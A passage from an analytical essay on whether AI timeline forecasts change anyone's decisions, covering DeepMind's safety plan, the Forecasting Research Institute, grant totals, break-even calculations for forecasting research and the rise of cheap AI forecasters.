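The plan that Shah and colleagues set out for Google DeepMind is similar. They were highly uncertain about when powerful AI would arrive but considered 2030 plausible, so they wanted an "anytime" approach, made up of safety measures that the company could introduce quickly if it had to. Some other methods might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but nobody knew whether they would be ready in time. The plan therefore mostly uses methods that fit easily into the way companies build AI now.

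This makes the plan better suited to early dates than to late ones, so it is closer to Fast than to Steady in the example. It assumes that developers will keep using roughly the current approach, and the supporting evidence extends only about five years ahead, to 2030. If progress stalls, the team expects the plan's failure to do fairly little harm, because the severe risks would also be much smaller. If a different kind of AI replaces the current one, many of the measures would no longer be appropriate and the company would have to rethink its strategy.

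The team also postponed work on some risks until there was more evidence. They assumed that AI's abilities wouldn't jump suddenly without a large increase in computing power or research effort, so researchers would see a new risk coming. They didn't assume they would have much warning, because if AI speeds up AI research, several years of progress could happen in far less time. They expected to need AI's help with safety research to keep up.

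One of the risks they postponed was goal drift, in which an AI system's aims change as it reasons and learns after training. They thought current systems were too poor at this kind of learning for the risk to be pressing. Part of their evidence was ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Sarma and colleagues report that by February 2026, Google's own Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored about 85% on a harder version of the test, but they couldn't tell whether it had become better at abstract reasoning or just at that type of puzzle. If Google had agreed in advance on a score that would reopen the question of goal drift, its researchers could have started work without first settling what the result meant.

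## Whether forecasts change what people do

Many readers of AI timelines probably read a forecast and carry on as before, so it has no decision value for them. Few have decided in advance how they will use the evidence, as a company does when it agrees which test score will make it reconsider a question. There is little evidence about how often forecasts change choices, and much of it comes from professional forecasters.

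### What the Forecasting Research Institute can show

In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026), a successful forecaster reported finding little sign that forecasts had improved decisions. Josh Rosenberg, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that year that the institute had informed AI companies' policies for handling more capable models, advised senior American national security officials, and contributed to research at American and British government agencies. He couldn't publish the details. The institute has mainly shown its case studies to its funders and let them judge the work's value.

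Outsiders can partly check one of Rosenberg's examples. He said the institute's 2022 tournament partly inspired a programme at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which invited proposals in late 2023 for harder and more realistic tests of AI agents and had awarded $25 million by July 2024. Tournament participants expected AI to reach top scores on most existing tests within a few years, but people who agreed about the scores still disagreed about how AI would affect the world. The foundation's announcement is consistent with his account. It cites the tournament as evidence that debate rarely produces agreement and a follow-up project as an early sign that harder tests might change minds, and it thanks the institute's Ezra Karger for comments on a draft.

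The announcement also gives reasons unrelated to the tournament, such as GPT-4's surprising abilities and researchers' widespread dissatisfaction with existing tests, so the foundation might have run the programme anyway. Suppose the grants did 20% more good than the next-best use of the $25 million, and the tournament raised the chance of the programme going ahead by ten percentage points. Its contribution would then be worth $500,000. Both percentages are made up, but somebody would have to estimate the real ones before the $25 million could count as evidence of the tournament's value. The example is also only weakly relevant to timelines, because the foundation used a finding about why people disagree, not a date.

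In 2023 the same foundation offered prizes for arguments that could change its mind about when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. The contest drew 135 entries, and one of the two first prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets don't expect such AI within 30 years. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, also announced a separate $75,000 prize for the institute's tournament and called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to the foundation's views on AI. The foundation seems unusually willing to listen, but Schukraft didn't report any grant that it had changed as a result.

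Rosenberg also pointed to citations in official reports. The largest of these reports is the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations helped review it. In the foreword, Yoshua Bengio writes that the team drew on research by the institute and the OECD to give policymakers more specific scenarios and forecasts. The forecasts reached governments, but the report makes no policy recommendations, so a citation in it can't show that any government chose differently.

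Even if the institute's advice was shown to have influenced AI companies, it might not have helped. One person who replied to Rosenberg thought the companies' policies were weak or ignored, and that the companies would have behaved the same way without the institute. Another suspected that the advice had made the policies worse, because superforecasters tend to think AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Rosenberg answered that the work was mostly about biological and cyber risks and the safeguards against them, where superforecasters and specialists roughly agree. Outsiders can't settle this while the details are confidential, but an independent reviewer who signed a non-disclosure agreement could. The critic who started the discussion offered to sign one.

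### From a percentage to a decision

Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers underuse forecasts partly because they can't tell from a probability alone what an action would change. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a particular policy would make it more or less likely. The foreign-policy think tank fp21 makes a similar point in *Forecasting in Policymaking*, which treats every policy as a bet that an intervention will change the outcome. A forecast that assumes the intervention happens would make officials spell out what they expect it to achieve.

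A forecast date for AGI is of little help in designing export controls or a pause, because these policies are meant to change how AI develops. It is more useful for decisions that only adapt to AI. For example, a student's choice to start a doctorate won't affect when AGI arrives, so the only forecast they need is the chance that they will finish before it does.

Forecasters also choose questions that nobody's decision depends on. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere looked at the opening questions of a Metaculus tournament on AI, which covered how many papers on language processing researchers would post online, what share of American GDP would come from software and information services, and how much graphics performance a dollar would buy. He suggested asking instead whether particular safety research programmes will succeed,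 or how a funder will later judge its own grants. These are closer to real choices, though he accepted that they may be worse forecasting questions.

Senior officials often don't know which risks they should be looking at, according to a former senior policy adviser at the British Treasury who now runs the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation. A precise answer to somebody else's question therefore doesn't help them. People building AI forecasting tools told the adviser that their users wanted help finding the right questions more than they wanted probabilities. The adviser had worked with ministers who couldn't read a graph properly, and said that a minister's private office may send advice back as too technical if it includes a percentage.

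The adviser has a stake in this argument, because the Swift Centre runs forecasting workshops for officials and competes for funding with the research and platforms they criticise. But the account is first-hand, and it suggests that forecasts can lose much of their value before they reach a decision.

The adviser thinks forecasts are most useful when two people in the same room discover that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart. Officials who say that something "could" happen may never notice such a gap. In the Fast and Slow example, someone who puts the chance of "soon" at 20% and a colleague who puts it at 60% are on opposite sides of the 43% switch point, so they should prefer different plans. They can find this out without a new study by writing down the estimates they already have.

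*RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* describes how RAND's forecasting team collected predictions for a US government client on subjects including China's AI technology and the risk of conflict in the South China Sea. The client was using them in an effort to make decision-makers more aware of unlikely events with serious consequences. That may be useful, but it does not show that the forecasts changed a decision.

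RAND and Metaculus have since proposed a way to connect forecasts to planning. In Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman's *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, analysts write scenarios with the people who will use them, break each scenario into observable signals, and turn the most informative signals into forecasting questions. They then revise the scenarios as the answers come in and brief policymakers when the next plan is due. Agachi and colleagues call the method exploratory. Sarma and colleagues warn that this kind of planning rarely happens unless senior officials direct it.

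Brundage's team at OpenAI faced few of these obstacles. Its members understood and believed their forecasts, and their jobs gave them a reason to act on them, yet the forecasts, though good, did little to help them prepare. After about a decade in AI policy, Brundage could recall few cases in which greater confidence about timelines would have helped much, beyond persuading people to take AGI seriously. He called this the most hand-wavy of his reasons for thinking timeline research is overrated, since he was arguing from an absence of examples.

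He also said he would change his mind if he saw several historical cases in which people sensibly changed their plans because of timeline work and couldn't have justified the change from the evidence already available. Four years later, such cases are still hard to find. Many people have changed their plans. Todd thinks the shift to shorter timelines between 2022 and 2024 should have led many effective altruists to reassess their plans, and 80,000 Hours uses timeline forecasts in its career advice. But there doesn't seem to be a published survey of what AI safety researchers or funders did differently after a timeline update. One would be cheap to run. Researchers could ask people to write down their plans and the probability at which they would change them, then ask again six months after the next big revision to timelines.

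### Experiments in other fields

The economist Eva Vivalt, who works on a platform for forecasting social science results, said in the 2026 discussion that she knew of no randomised trials of what forecasts do for the organisations that use them. She was planning a trial of how forecasts affect decision-making in her own field. It has no published results yet, and its funding is uncertain. Coefficient Giving closed its forecasting programme while it was considering a proposal from her, and she expected to pay for some of her forecasting work from her own research budget.

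Vivalt was confident that organisations and governments that together spend more than $100 billion a year were interested in forecasts, but she expected the vast majority of those interested to do nothing substantive with them. She suggested measuring how much the rest gain by tracking which parts of a budget forecasts inform, and then how much they change the spending.

The closest experimental evidence on officials is about research findings rather than forecasts. *How Research Affects Policy*, by Hjort and colleagues, measured what 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors, would pay to learn the results of policy evaluations. A summary by the Chazen Institute, *The Power of Knowledge*, reports that the officials were willing to pay, and that they were more likely to change their beliefs if a study had a large sample. In a second experiment, the researchers told some mayors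 that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, and those mayors' municipalities became ten percentage points more likely to send such letters.

So officials can act on research. But a reminder letter is cheap, the mayor can order it, and research has shown what it will achieve. Officials given an arrival date for AGI would still have to work out what to do about it. *Formal Evidence* describes an experiment in which policymakers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops gave significant weight to advice from local experts, though they also valued evaluations carried out in their own country. A government may therefore respond more to its own advisers' interpretation of a timeline study than to the study itself.

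In one experiment, economists gave farmers in randomly chosen Indian villages a long-range forecast of when the monsoon would begin. Farmers who received worse news than they had expected planted less land, and those who received better news spent more on inputs such as seed and fertiliser. This shows that people will change expensive plans because of a predicted date. But farmers face the same choice every year and know what an early or late monsoon means for each crop, while nobody has that kind of experience with AGI.

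The US National Academies found that people who use weather and climate forecasts can make quite different decisions from those that forecasters or models of rational choice would predict. The way a forecast is presented also affects decisions. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using a tool that described the uncertainty either as scenarios or as forecasts. Both groups explored similar options, but people given scenarios more often chose strategies that worked across the whole range of possibilities, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases. A funder might also choose a more robust plan after reading three stories about AI than after reading one probability distribution based on the same evidence.

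Forecasts are easiest to use when they go straight into a calculation. Vivalt says she would no longer run an experiment without using forecasts of the result to help decide how many participants she needs. *Forecasting Social Science* analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects and found that the average forecast was a good guide to the actual effect, though usually too high. Researchers can correct for that bias. Few users of AI timelines put them into a calculation, but a funder could do so by setting a budget in proportion to the chance of early AI.

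### Plans made worse by a forecast

People often treat the median date of a forecast as a deadline, although half the probability falls after it. Elmore has noticed that people think their work must be finished by then or it won't count. She argues that they should add up what a project achieves over its whole life, including its early years and any years after the median.

Suppose a campaign group achieves 1 unit of good in its first year, 2 in its second and so on up to 5 in its fifth, then stays at 5. Its organiser's median forecast is that AI will arrive in four years. The organiser sees that the group will peak too late, and spends three months finding a quicker project that achieves 2 units a year.

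| AI arrives after | Total from the campaign group | Total from the quicker project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 years | 3 | 3.5 |
| 3 years | 6 | 5.5 |
| 4 years | 10 | 7.5 |
| 6 years | 20 | 11.5 |

Even if AI arrives at the median date, before the group reaches its peak, the organiser does better by staying with the group. Counting later dates makes the difference larger. If the yearly chance of AI arriving is constant, the group averages about 19 units and the quicker project about 10. Elmore had seen people make this mistake with PauseAI, when some supporters argued that protests take too long to build up and that the group should just try to go viral online.

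Frequent revisions add to the damage if people follow the median closely. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later during 2025 and then earlier again by April 2026. Someone who started a slow project after the first revision and dropped it after the second would have lost time switching twice and finished nothing. Todd, who is much more interested in timelines than Elmore is, agrees that people shouldn't adjust their plans from month to month.

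More accurate research wouldn't correct these mistakes, and a more precise median might make people even more likely to treat it as a deadline. Forecasters and career advisers would help more by working out what a typical project achieves at several arrival dates, as in the table.

### Persuading people who had ignored AI

Timeline work can also matter by bringing new people to the subject. Suppose an official should start preparing for AGI if the chance of it arriving within ten years is at least 10%. The official has never looked into it and would put the chance at 2%. After reading a detailed scenario, they raise their estimate to 15% and start preparing. A specialist whose estimate was already 40% learns nothing from the same scenario, so it has no value for the specialist's own decisions.

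Several people in the field think forecasts have influenced people on a large scale. Rosenberg mentions that popular YouTube videos are based on *AI 2027*. Todd wrote about short timelines for readers outside effective altruism because most of them hadn't heard the arguments. tlevin thinks empirical work on forecasts has already drawn attention to AGI from people in government who would otherwise be busy with other problems. Even Elmore exempts *AI 2027* from her complaint about timelines. These are the impressions of people close to the work, and none of them measured how many readers changed their minds or acted afterwards.

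More research may not persuade many more people. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project on AI risk barely changed their views. Brundage expected that slightly more evidence for AGI would not persuade anyone unmoved by the existing evidence. Elmore thinks dates are a poor way to persuade the public or elites, because they cause panic and lead people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the danger. tlevin replied that a specific forecast can help people who vaguely feel that AI is inevitable and that nothing can be done.

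Persuading people also requires different work from researching timelines. The official in the example needed a clear account of what specialists already knew, which a good writer could provide without new research. Someone who wants to persuade also expects to move readers in one direction, whereas new evidence could move a well-informed reader either way. This is honest if readers simply haven't seen the evidence. But a group that wanted to alarm people would be tempted to publish only results that point to an early date. If it announced "soon" whatever it found, its reports would not help an organisation choose between Fast and Slow.

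People persuaded that timelines are short may not do what the persuader hoped. One commenter on Elmore's post feared that investors convinced of short timelines would rush money into AI companies and speed up the race. A researcher had the same worry before publishing a timelines paper, but found that the venture capitalists who made contact afterwards mostly wanted to back start-ups that build products on existing models. The researcher also saw no jump in the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, and thought that people who took short timelines seriously nearly always came to care about the risks too. The researcher acknowledged that people who contact a researcher aren't a representative sample.

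A missed date could damage the whole field's credibility. In *AI 2027*, most of the humans at the fictional company OpenBrain can no longer contribute usefully by June 2027. One of the people behind the scenario, commenting on the LessWrong copy of the 2026 post, was quite worried about what would happen if this took until 2030, a bit more than twice as long as predicted. The commenter guessed that many readers would still give the scenario some credit, because so far they had tended to judge it by whether events were moving in its direction and whether it had been more accurate than their own expectations.

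## What the research costs and whether it pays

A forecast may improve someone's plans and still not be worth the money and time it took. Nobody seems to have published a total cost for research on AI timelines alone. But a dispute in 2026 led to a figure for spending on forecasting as a whole, and grant records roughly indicate how much of that went to timelines.

### What funders have paid

In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, the post Rosenberg answered, Marcus Abramovitch estimated that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. He argued that funders who make long-shot bets have to stop when those bets fail, and that they should have results to show after spending this much. Other charities could point to hundreds of millions of hens freed from cages, or about 200,000 lives saved from malaria, but he could find nothing comparable for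 forecasting.

The $100 million covers forecasting of every kind, including general platforms, tournaments and a programming language for making estimates. The figure is approximate because Abramovitch hadn't added up every grant. The head of the Swift Centre corrected his claim that the centre had received millions, since most of its income came from clients. Another commenter guessed that forecasting gets about $10 million a year of the money available for AI and the long-term future, and only if the count includes METR and *AI 2027*.

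Grant records allow a closer estimate. Open Philanthropy recommended all the grants below. The largest, recorded in Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*, was for the science of forecasting and its use in high-stakes policy. Epoch AI's first grant, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)*, was for studying trends in machine learning and forecasting transformative AI.

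| Grant | Amount | Listed by |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, December 2022 | $6.3 million | Good Ventures |
| Forecasting Research Institute, February 2025 | $10.1 million | Good Ventures |
| Forecasting Research Institute, panel of AI experts | $1.07 million | Open Philanthropy |
| Epoch AI, June 2022 | $1.96 million | Open Philanthropy |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | $6.9 million | Open Philanthropy |
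| Epoch AI, "worldview investigations" | $0.2 million | Open Philanthropy |
| Metaculus, May 2022 | $5.5 million | Good Ventures |
| Metaculus, April 2023 | $3 million | Good Ventures |
| Metaculus, April 2024 | $2.75 million | Good Ventures |

These grants come to about $38 million. Spending on timelines is easiest to separate out for the expert panel, although its members also forecast AI's economic effects. If timelines account for all of the panel's cost, half of Epoch's and a tenth of everything else, the total is about $8 million. Counting all of Epoch's cost and a quarter of the rest raises it to $17 million. These shares are guesses, and the totals leave out METR, the AI Futures Project and other funders. Still, timeline research probably accounts for only a small part of Abramovitch's figure.

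Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund gave out $15.9 million in 2025, according to a commenter on Abramovitch's post. The fund has been inactive since March 30, 2026, though Coefficient Giving still makes what it considers key forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI. Coefficient Giving had also planned to spend $8 million to $10 million on AI tools for forecasting and sound reasoning. In February, it updated its *Request for Proposals* to warn that it would fund fewer projects than it had announced. Abramovitch still expected it to give forecasting at least $5 million a year in 2026 and 2027.

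Now that the fund has closed, forecasting proposals compete with other kinds of grant proposals. One commenter thought this would make the successful forecasting proposals more useful. Timeline studies should have to compete in this way, because the same money could pay for safety research or policy work.

### The cost in people's time

Grants cover only some of the time people spend on forecasting. Abramovitch estimated that forecasting had taken thousands of person-years, much of it part-time activity on sites such as Manifold. At $100,000 a year, even 1,000 person-years would cost as much as all the grants he counted. But many of those hours were spent on a hobby, and people who bet on elections for fun wouldn't necessarily have done safety research instead.

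Some forecasting takes little time to organise. The organiser of a yearly survey in which hundreds of people predict AI benchmarks and revenue spent 18 hours setting up the 2026 round, and guessed that helpers spent another 20 to 60. The survey was meant to show whether AI was progressing faster than people had expected, and who was good at predicting it. The organiser still considered running it a borderline decision. Respondents probably spent more time on the survey than the organiser and helpers did. If 300 respondents took an hour each, their total would be roughly four to eight times as long.

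An hour of timelines research displaces the most valuable work when it comes from someone who would otherwise have worked on making AI safe. The main worry about a large prize for forecasting arguments in 2022 was that it would draw such people away from safety work.

### The Future Fund's prize

In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX fortune, offered up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed its probabilities on three questions: whether AGI would arrive by January 2043, whether it would arrive by January 2100, and whether, if it arrived by 2070, a loss of control over AI would cause human extinction or something nearly as bad. FTX collapsed that November, so the prize is better evidence of how much a funder was willing to pay for this research than of what the research achieved.

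A $1.5 million prize is a modest price for a large funder to pay for research that changes its mind. If new probabilities led the fund to redirect $7.5 million of its grants, and that money then did 20% more good, the gain would cover the prize. One commenter thought the fund might switch almost entirely to AI if it concluded that the danger was very high. The fund also didn't have to guess which study would be important, because it would pay only for work that changed its estimates.

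Unsuccessful entries also take time to write, although the funder doesn't pay for that time. If each of the 135 entries to Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest took two weeks, the entrants spent more than five years of working time in total.

*Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?* (2022) objected that a large reward for one kind of work is harmful in a field where nobody is sure which work matters most. Many people in AI safety choose the projects they think are most useful, and a big prize could draw them away. The post also cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a system helps only in proportion to the time the system spends on that part. If a step takes 10% of the time, removing it makes the whole system only 11% faster. Likewise, better forecasts can't improve the many decisions that don't depend on them.

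The post also argued that people trying to solve the problem learn things useful for forecasting, while forecasters learn less that helps solve it. A researcher who spends a year on a safety method will find out whether it is promising and also make some progress.

A forecaster replied that the exercise can show people whether AI safety deserves priority, and might show that it doesn't. That October, the forecaster's group had estimated the risk of nuclear war, and the estimate had affected some decisions.

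By the next day, the post's author thought the arguments mattered less than they had seemed to. The author now claimed only that more forecasting is wasteful for people whose estimates already favour direct work and are unlikely to move far enough to change that. Most full-time safety researchers probably meet this switch-point test. The Future Fund may not have, since it was still deciding how much of its money should go to AI.

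### A break-even sum

An illustrative sum shows how much timeline research could be worth to funders. Suppose they are going to spend $1 billion on AI safety, and the best use of 30% of it depends on when AI arrives. New research has a 10% chance of changing how they spend that part. When it does, the money does as much good as 20% more money would have done under the old plan. The research is then worth

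$1 billion × 30% × 10% × 20% = $6 million

Halving any of the four numbers halves the result, so the one that could be furthest from the truth matters most. The ranges in the table are guesses.

| Input | Starting value | Range | Value of the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $1 billion | $0.5 billion to $2 billion | $3 million to $12 million |
| Share that depends on the date | 30% | 10% to 50% | $2 million to $10 million |
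| Chance that the research changes the choice | 10% | 1% to 25% | $0.6 million to $15 million |
| Gain when it does | 20% | 5% to 40% | $1.5 million to $12 million |

The estimate of the research's value depends most on the chance that it changes the funder's choice. A funder knows its budget and can check which of its grants depend on the date. It is much harder to say how likely a study is to change the funder's mind, especially since there are so few documented cases of forecasts changing decisions. The research is worth $50,000 if all three percentages are at the bottom of their ranges, and $50 million if they are all at the top.

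The estimate of a 20% gain should also account for changes that turn out to be mistakes. If a good change gains 20%, a bad one loses 20%, and a third of the changes are bad, the average gain is less than 7% and the research is worth only $2 million.

Research that was certain to change the choice would be worth $60 million, so a study breaks even if its chance of changing the choice equals its cost divided by $60 million.

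| Research | Cost | Chance of changing the choice needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| The yearly survey, for 78 hours of organisers' time at $100 an hour | $7,800 | About 1 in 7,700 |
| The panel of AI experts | $1.07 million | 1.8% |
| The lower guess for timeline work in the grants above | $8 million | 13% |
| All the forecasting in Abramovitch's estimate | $100 million | Impossible |

The survey and the panel look cheap on these figures. The $100 million could pay for itself only by also improving other decisions, which most of it was meant to do anyway.

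If the spending guided by a forecast grows from $1 billion to $10 billion and the percentages stay the same, the forecast's value rises from $6 million to $60 million at no extra cost. Charitable funding for AI is growing very quickly, which strengthens the case for timeline research as long as enough of the new money goes to projects that depend on when advanced AI arrives.

The money already spent shouldn't decide whether a funder makes the next grant. Someone replying to Abramovitch gave the example of a programme that has cost $100 million and produced $10 million of value. If another $10 million would raise the value to $30 million, the funder should spend it, even though the programme would still be a failure overall. Past results are useful only as evidence of what the next grant will achieve. Abramovitch's complaint is still somewhat relevant as such evidence, because a funder should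 be less confident about the 10% when the field has few visible successes.

### How small a share is small enough

Governments and philanthropists are spending many billions of dollars on AI policy, and Rosenberg thought it reasonable to put a very small fraction of that into understanding what AI is likely to do, since the research could guide the rest. He wanted funders to treat measurement as a separate field, alongside technical safety and governance. He also thought they should compare his institute with think tanks and data publishers such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are spread across many readers and hard to count.

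The break-even share of a budget for timeline research is 30% × 10% × 20%, or 0.6%, whatever the budget's size. Spending 1% of a $1 billion budget on it would cost $10 million, more than the $6 million the research would be worth. The right share for all measurement of AI could be higher, because whenever AGI arrives, companies and governments also need to know whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

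One person objected that almost all of Rosenberg's examples were about AI, so the institute's work should have to outperform other AI safety grants. The objector considered this a much harder test. Rosenberg broadly agreed with the comparison. Most of the institute's funding had gone to AI projects or to automating forecasting, and he thought funders should mainly judge the institute on that work.

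A superforecaster at Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, shared some of Abramovitch's scepticism but thought it was too early to know whether the spending had worked. The superforecaster knew of no important institution that would respond differently to a forecast of 65% than to one of 63%, and saw little reason to pay for greater precision. Founders Pledge had recently paid to start a forecasting practice at an international security think tank. Almost everyone interviewed before that grant saw good forecasts as a side effect of the work of producing them, which includes finding useful questions and bringing disagreements into the open.

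A funder could pay an organisation to forecast the questions its own plans depend on, instead of paying outsiders to refine a published median estimate of AI timelines. An organisation with a decision to make would know how it was going to use the answer.

### When a forecast costs $8

The price of an ordinary forecast has fallen sharply. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), Alexander asked an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, and gave a 7% chance, citing 212 sources. Alexander estimated that a team of human superforecasters would take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Nobody will know for years whether these forecasts were right.

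AI forecasters seem to be about as accurate as the best people on questions that resolve soon. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters' answers dated from 2024. The institute had listed this among its caveats and planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

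Metaculus tests professional forecasters against AI systems on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

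A budget of $1 million buys 50 forecasts at $20,000 each, or 125,000 at $8 each. The lower price also makes forecasts worthwhile for much smaller decisions. A donor who gives $1,000 a year could gain the equivalent of $200 from a 20% improvement, so an $8 forecast pays for itself if it has a 4% chance of producing that improvement.

But people don't act on forecasts just because they are cheap. Alexander also asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and the rival system 2.2%. His movement had recently put most of its money and energy into getting such a treaty. He admitted to an "uh oh" moment but remained hopeful, because he thought the question was too different from those on which AI forecasters had done well.

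He may be right, given how far both AI and human forecasters have underestimated AI progress. But people could easily use the same excuse to dismiss any unwelcome forecast, unless they agree beforehand how well an AI forecaster must do on short-range questions about AI. In his November post, Alexander thought effective altruists would be easier to persuade than politicians, so a system that could forecast AI well might quickly affect grants for AI safety.

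Paying people for more ordinary forecasts is now hard to justify, unless the forecasts are used as a standard for judging AI forecasts. Choosing the questions is more valuable. In a call for proposals, Coefficient Giving gave the example of a candidate whose chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%, a change that matters a great deal but gives most people no reason to act differently. AI may soon take over choosing the questions too, because the same call offered funding for AI that breaks vague questions into measurable ones.

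New measurements, such as a trial of how much AI speeds up programmers, are harder for AI forecasters to replace, because the forecasters can only use studies that have already been run. A funder with $1 million for timelines research would now probably learn more by paying for such a trial than by convening another panel. AI forecasters could then use the results to make forecasts for a few dollars a question.
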